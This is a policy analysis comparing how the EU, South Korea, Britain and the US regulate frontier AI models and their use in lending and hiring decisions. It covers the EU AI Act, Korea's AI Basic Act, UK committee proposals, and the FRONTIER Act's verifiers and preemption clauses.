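In Britain and the US, no public body is responsible for checking whether a frontier model penalises career gaps before vendors build loan and hiring products on it. The EU and South Korea have each passed a law that covers both the model and its use in lending and hiring decisions. Most proposals in London and Washington deal with the model and would leave lending and hiring to the regulators, courts and states that oversee them now.

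### The EU: one law, two kinds of enforcer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission's AI Office power over general-purpose models and leaves most high-risk uses to national authorities. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring (point 5(b)) and software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates (point 4(a)), so both products in the running example would count as high-risk.

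The developer has had duties since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires it to document the model, publish a summary of its training content, and give vendors the information they need to understand what the model can and can't do. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

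The vendor must manage the risks of its product, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 10 also requires vendors to examine their data for bias, but a vendor that doesn't train a model has to examine only the data it uses for testing. This is reasonable, since these vendors never see the developer's training data. Article 43 is harder to defend, because it has the vendor of a credit or hiring product certify its own compliance, with no outside check before it starts selling.

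The bank and the employer must both tell applicants that they use such a product. The bank must also assess the product's effect on fundamental rights before using it, which most private employers don't have to do. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the product's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank's financial supervisor enforces the Act against the bank (Article 74(6)). Each country chooses an authority to oversee employers, and that authority can ask questions before anyone complains.

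Article 75 links national supervisors to the AI Office. Suppose the German financial supervisor finds that the loan product penalises career gaps, and the vendor blames the model. If the supervisor can't get the information it needs from the model's developer, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office can force the developer to hand the information over, and must pass on whatever is relevant within 30 days. The FCA can also ask AISI for help, but AISI can't force the developer to answer.

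Even so, the AI Office can only pass on results from tests that someone has run. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that names four systemic risks they must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, although the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias as a possible risk of general-purpose models. A developer could therefore follow the code carefully without ever testing how its model treats gaps in a job applicant's career.

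The EU's 2026 amendments also postponed the half of the law that would help loan applicants most. The duties on credit scoring and recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Products already on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

In the meantime, European applicants rely on equality and data-protection law, which protects them more than it appears to. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders draw heavily on its score. The same reasoning might well apply to the vendor of the loan product.

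European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in 2025, complaining that the rules were complex and overlapping. The technical standards vendors needed for compliance were also late. Digital-rights groups opposed the delay because it leaves people exposed while lenders and employers adopt the products. Both complaints seem right. Vendors can't easily follow standards that don't exist yet, but applicants rejected by their products in 2027 would still go without the rules' protection.

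### South Korea: an institute with a legal basis

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules on AI in lending and hiring will apply. Article 2 defines "high-impact" AI and gives hiring and loan screening as examples of evaluations that can significantly affect a person's rights. Under Article 34, businesses that supply high-impact systems must manage the risks, explain the results and the main criteria as far as technically possible, and keep a person in charge. Article 32 separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

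The country's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research body. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a basis in law, which Britain's AISI still lacks. It can study risks and develop evaluation methods, but the Ministry of Science and ICT has the power to investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The Act allows but doesn't require the minister to run an institute, so a future minister could probably close it without asking the legislature.

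This arrangement is simpler than the European one because it puts the model, the product and the testers under one ministry. The ministry could ask the institute to examine the frontier model and then order the CV vendor to fix its product. Financial and data-protection regulators keep their own powers over the bank, and their rules let people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

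Korean civil-society groups object to how the Act classifies people. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer it in a product or service. A company that buys a CV-screening product for its own hiring is more likely to count as a "user", whom the Act protects. An applicant it rejects is an "affected person", who has weaker rights and no contract with the vendor. Start-ups have also complained that they can't tell whether their products are high-impact.

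The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It says the Act is meant to help a young industry grow and that companies need time to learn the rules. A fine of that size would matter little to a large vendor, so enforcement will depend largely on whether the ministry is willing to issue orders.

### Britain: who should police the models

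On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. In its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the committee proposed keeping AISI as a source of technical evidence and creating a separate regulator for high-risk models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use.

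Developers had told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. The MPs found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. They listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reports, and poor protection for whistleblowers. They also pointed out that nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely.

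Under this plan, ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers might still be wary of AISI, because its evidence could lead to a ban. But a legal right of access would matter more than their goodwill, as the refusals of September 2026 showed.

The plan may not help the woman in the running example. The first weakness the committee lists is that Britain has no definition of unacceptable harm from AI. If ministers defined it to include widespread discrimination, the regulator could require the developer to show that its model doesn't score people lower for career gaps. If they limited it to weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, nothing would change for the FCA and the employment tribunals. But the committee also wants clearer responsibility across the AI supply chain and better routes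 to redress, which could help her under either definition.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a much broader regulator in 2026. In its statement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee objects that British law applies to AI mostly at the point of deployment, which puts the burden on users instead of designers. It wants a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the regulator would write codes of practice, impose sanctions and be the central contact for people with concerns about AI.

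Developers, vendors and deployers would all have to carry out due diligence, with heavier duties for riskier systems. This would be a big change for rejected job applicants, who could complain to one body without knowing whether the employer, the vendor or the developer was at fault. That body could trace the fault through all three. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee's report covers discrimination and the difficulty of challenging a decision when people don't know AI was involved.

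The drawback of a general AI regulator is that its work could overlap with the FCA's. Both could investigate the loan product, and they might reach different conclusions about the same career gap. The EU avoids much of this overlap by making the financial supervisor its AI enforcer for banks, and Britain could do the same. There would be much less overlap in hiring, which has less existing oversight.

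A new body also might not fix the problem that regulators raise. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several told the human rights committee their greatest difficulty was a shortage of resources, not of legal powers. On that evidence, Parliament might help applicants more by giving the equality commission 20 data scientists than by setting up another regulator. Microsoft and Meta, which both gave evidence, were broadly happy with the current British approach. Meta's representative called it "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", though Meta has a reason to favour it because it puts no binding duties on the company's models.

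ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, wants to make AISI the regulator. AISI already employs the testers, and a new regulator would have to hire from the same small pool or depend on AISI for technical judgement. But the Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that developers share more with a body that can't punish them. The change could also weaken oversight of lending and hiring. If AISI had to license or block frontier models, it would have even less time to work on discrimination, which ministers have already told it not to focus on.

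Parliamentarians have also proposed amendments on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill updates the rules that protect essential services and their suppliers from cyber-attack, so it is a reasonable place for duties on models that can break into networks. Because amendments must fall within the bill's scope, it is poorly suited to dealing with other AI problems, such as models that wrongly reject loan applications.

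The government hasn't accepted either committee's plan. In December 2026 its position is still that ministers are considering every option and will legislate where necessary, as Narayan said in the autumn. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for Growth* would be due by mid-January 2027. Backbenchers have introduced their own bills, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

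### The FRONTIER Act: outside verifiers

The main American bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. They later split it into 11 bills to suit House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

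The June draft would have given CAISI, the American safety institute, $100 million a year and put it in charge of the new system of outside checks, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to audit the large developers, which would have given it power over the auditors, though not directly over the models.

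The July bill gives that job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
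| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

The yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own plan. The verifier has the harder task of judging whether that plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

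That could be a lenient test. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. It would pass on a simple reading of the bill, even though few people would call a 1% chance of such a disaster acceptable. A strict verifier could put more weight on the worst outcomes, but the developer would have grounds to object.

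Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and later in renewable periods of 90 days. Violating a suspension order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations of the bill would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

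The bill would also stop the federal government from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. Even if officials feared an imminent catastrophe, they couldn't use export controls again, as they did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They would have to put their reasons in writing, and defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

The catastrophic-risk rules don't cover biased lending or hiring decisions, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. Wages lost because of a biased model aren't damage to property, however large the total. The one useful link to lending and hiring is the report on each new model, which must cover its intended uses and restrictions. If the developer warned in that report against using the model for credit decisions, the vendor and the bank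 would have trouble claiming that they didn't know.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, defends the bill, arguing that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. But it also wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is sensible because, as the bill is written, the secretary's strongest power becomes available when there may be very little time left to use it.

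The verifiers have a conflict of interest, since the developer hires the firm that judges it. The bill tries to deal with this through rules on funding and independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned the developer. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Congress could reduce the conflict by having someone other than the developer choose the verifier.

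Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The article's own concern is that a shortage of verifiers could delay new models and protect the largest companies. The bill partly addresses this, because only very large developers need a licensed verifier and Congress's auditors would report on the market each year. A government reviewer could have the same shortage, and developers couldn't go to another reviewer instead.

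### Testing the line between development and use

The argument over these bills has been more about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, than about verifiers. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. It defined development as whatever a developer does or directs before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have left in place state laws on the use of AI and general laws on civil rights, employment and privacy.

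Some rules could concern both models, which this division leaves to Washington, and decisions, which it leaves to the states. For example, a state might require the developer of a general-purpose model to test, before release, whether the model ranks a CV differently when only the name or a career gap changes, and to publish the results.

Although the rule is about a decision that states regulate, the June draft would almost certainly have overridden it, because the rule singles out AI developers and they do the test before deployment. Arguing that the rule is a civil rights law probably wouldn't help the state, because the draft protected civil rights laws that apply generally, and this one applies only to companies that build models.

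The federal part of the draft wouldn't have filled the gap, because the duties it placed on developers concerned catastrophic risk. For three years, nobody could have required the test. The state could have made every employer test its own product instead, but the total cost would have been much higher.

The July bill, by contrast, stops states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. A test for hiring bias has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the state's rule should survive.

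However, the bill preserves state laws on the use of AI as long as they put no duties on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer's lawyers would argue that this condition blocks the rule. The better reading is that the condition only limits which laws the clause protects, and that the ban itself covers just the three areas. But a court would have to decide, which might take years.

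The area on incident reports also complicates this, because it includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and the bill doesn't clearly limit these to catastrophes. If the state also required developers to report any serious hiring bias they found, developers could argue that this was in effect an incident report.

Other versions of the rule would fare as follows:

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
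|---|---|---|
| Developer must test its model for hiring bias before release | Overridden | Probably survives |
| Developer must repeat the test each year after release | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| CV vendor must test its finished product | Survives as a rule on the product, unless a court treats the vendor's work as model development | Probably survives |
| Employer must test the product before using it | Survives | Survives |
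| Developer must publish its tests for help with chemical weapons | Overridden | Overridden |

Under the June draft, the first two rows have an odd result. A state could have required the developer to look for the fault a year after release, but not before anyone had lost a job because of it.

The vendor's position is also uncertain. The July bill defines a developer as any company that builds, designs, trains or owns an AI model, and excludes companies that only deploy one. A vendor that sends text to someone else's model is probably not a developer, but one that retrains an open-weight model on old CVs probably is, and its system may also be the one that most needs testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks whether the protections for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

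The June draft would also have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Trahan's office named it among the affected laws, because it applies even to start-ups and open-source developers. A summary won't show why a model scores applicants with career gaps lower, but it is one of the few things outsiders can see about a closed model's training.

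### For and against preemption

The case for a national rule is strongest for rules on the model itself. A developer sells the same model in every state and can't sensibly train 50 versions of it, but an employer in Denver can follow Colorado's rules on hiring. Obernolte and Trahan made roughly this argument when they released the draft. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters.

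The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. A company has to read those 131 laws, though most probably have nothing to do with training a model.

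The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, and consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised its preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The hiring-bias rule lends their prediction some support. A company can benefit from such a case even if it loses, because a state that expects three years of litigation over a three-year freeze may not pass a law at all.

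One of the signers, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still making the argument at a debate in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was criticising the three-year limit in the June draft. The July bill overrides far fewer laws but has no end date, so a state that disliked the ban would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

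The sponsors have since moved closer to their critics' position. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The hiring-bias rule should then be safe, because the bill sets no hiring requirements that a state law could fall short of. It is less clear who would decide whether a state's law on catastrophic risk is more protective. For example, a state might require more frequent but weaker audits. Trahan hasn't released the full text.

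For people who want a loan or a job, the executive branch may be a bigger threat to state protections than either version of the bill. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Colorado's AI law covers lending and hiring, which Obernolte and Trahan have tried to leave to the states. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law.

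### Cantwell's framework and the new Congress

In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that covers both frontier models and human oversight of credit and employment decisions. The FRONTIER Act covers only frontier models. Her framework is therefore the closest proposal in Congress to the European design, in which one law covers both the model and the decision.

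Human oversight would require a person to read the loan applicant's file, which nobody did before the bank's product rejected her. It would also make someone at the bank answerable for the result, which a rule about models can't do.

Human review is a weak protection against a fault in the model. A recruiter with 168 rejected CVs to check will probably agree with most of the rankings, and the experiment by Karvonen and Marks suggests that reading the model's reasons may not help. Review works much better when the reviewer also has figures on how the product treats different groups. Expense is also a fair objection, particularly for small lenders and employers, who might respond by interviewing fewer people or going back to cruder filters.

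None of these federal plans is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped that a package combining the bills would get a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The bills that went to the Science Committee had cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September.

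Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) notes that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair that House committee. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

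That improves the prospects of rules on lending and hiring, and probably explains some of Trahan's move to a floor, but it doesn't settle who will write the rules. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, and lending and hiring fall under different committees from frontier models. President Trump would also have to sign any resulting bill, and his administration has spent the past two years withdrawing from disparate impact.

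### The designs compared

| Design | Power over the model | Power over the loan or hiring decision | Link between them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | National authorities, with financial supervisors for banks | National authorities can get information about a model through the AI Office | In force for models; from 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring |
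| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry, with an institute that advises | Science ministry for the product; existing regulators for the bank and employer | The same ministry oversees the model and the product | In force; no fines in the first year |
| UK business committee | New regulator, with AISI supplying evidence | Existing regulators and tribunals | Clearer responsibility across the supply chain | Awaiting the government's reply |
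| UK human rights committee | Single AI regulator | Single AI regulator alongside existing ones | One body can follow a fault from the decision back to the developer | Government hasn't accepted it |
| ControlAI | AISI, as a regulator | Existing regulators and tribunals | AISI could pass on what it finds | Proposal only |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Verifiers licensed by CAISI; states barred from regulating development for three years | States, courts and existing federal agencies | None for bias, and states couldn't create one before release | Split into 11 bills |
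| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and licensed verifiers | States, courts and existing federal agencies | Developer's public report on intended uses | In committee; sponsors are rewriting the preemption clause |
| Cantwell framework | Federal rules on frontier models | Federal rules on human oversight | Both subjects in one framework | Framework only |
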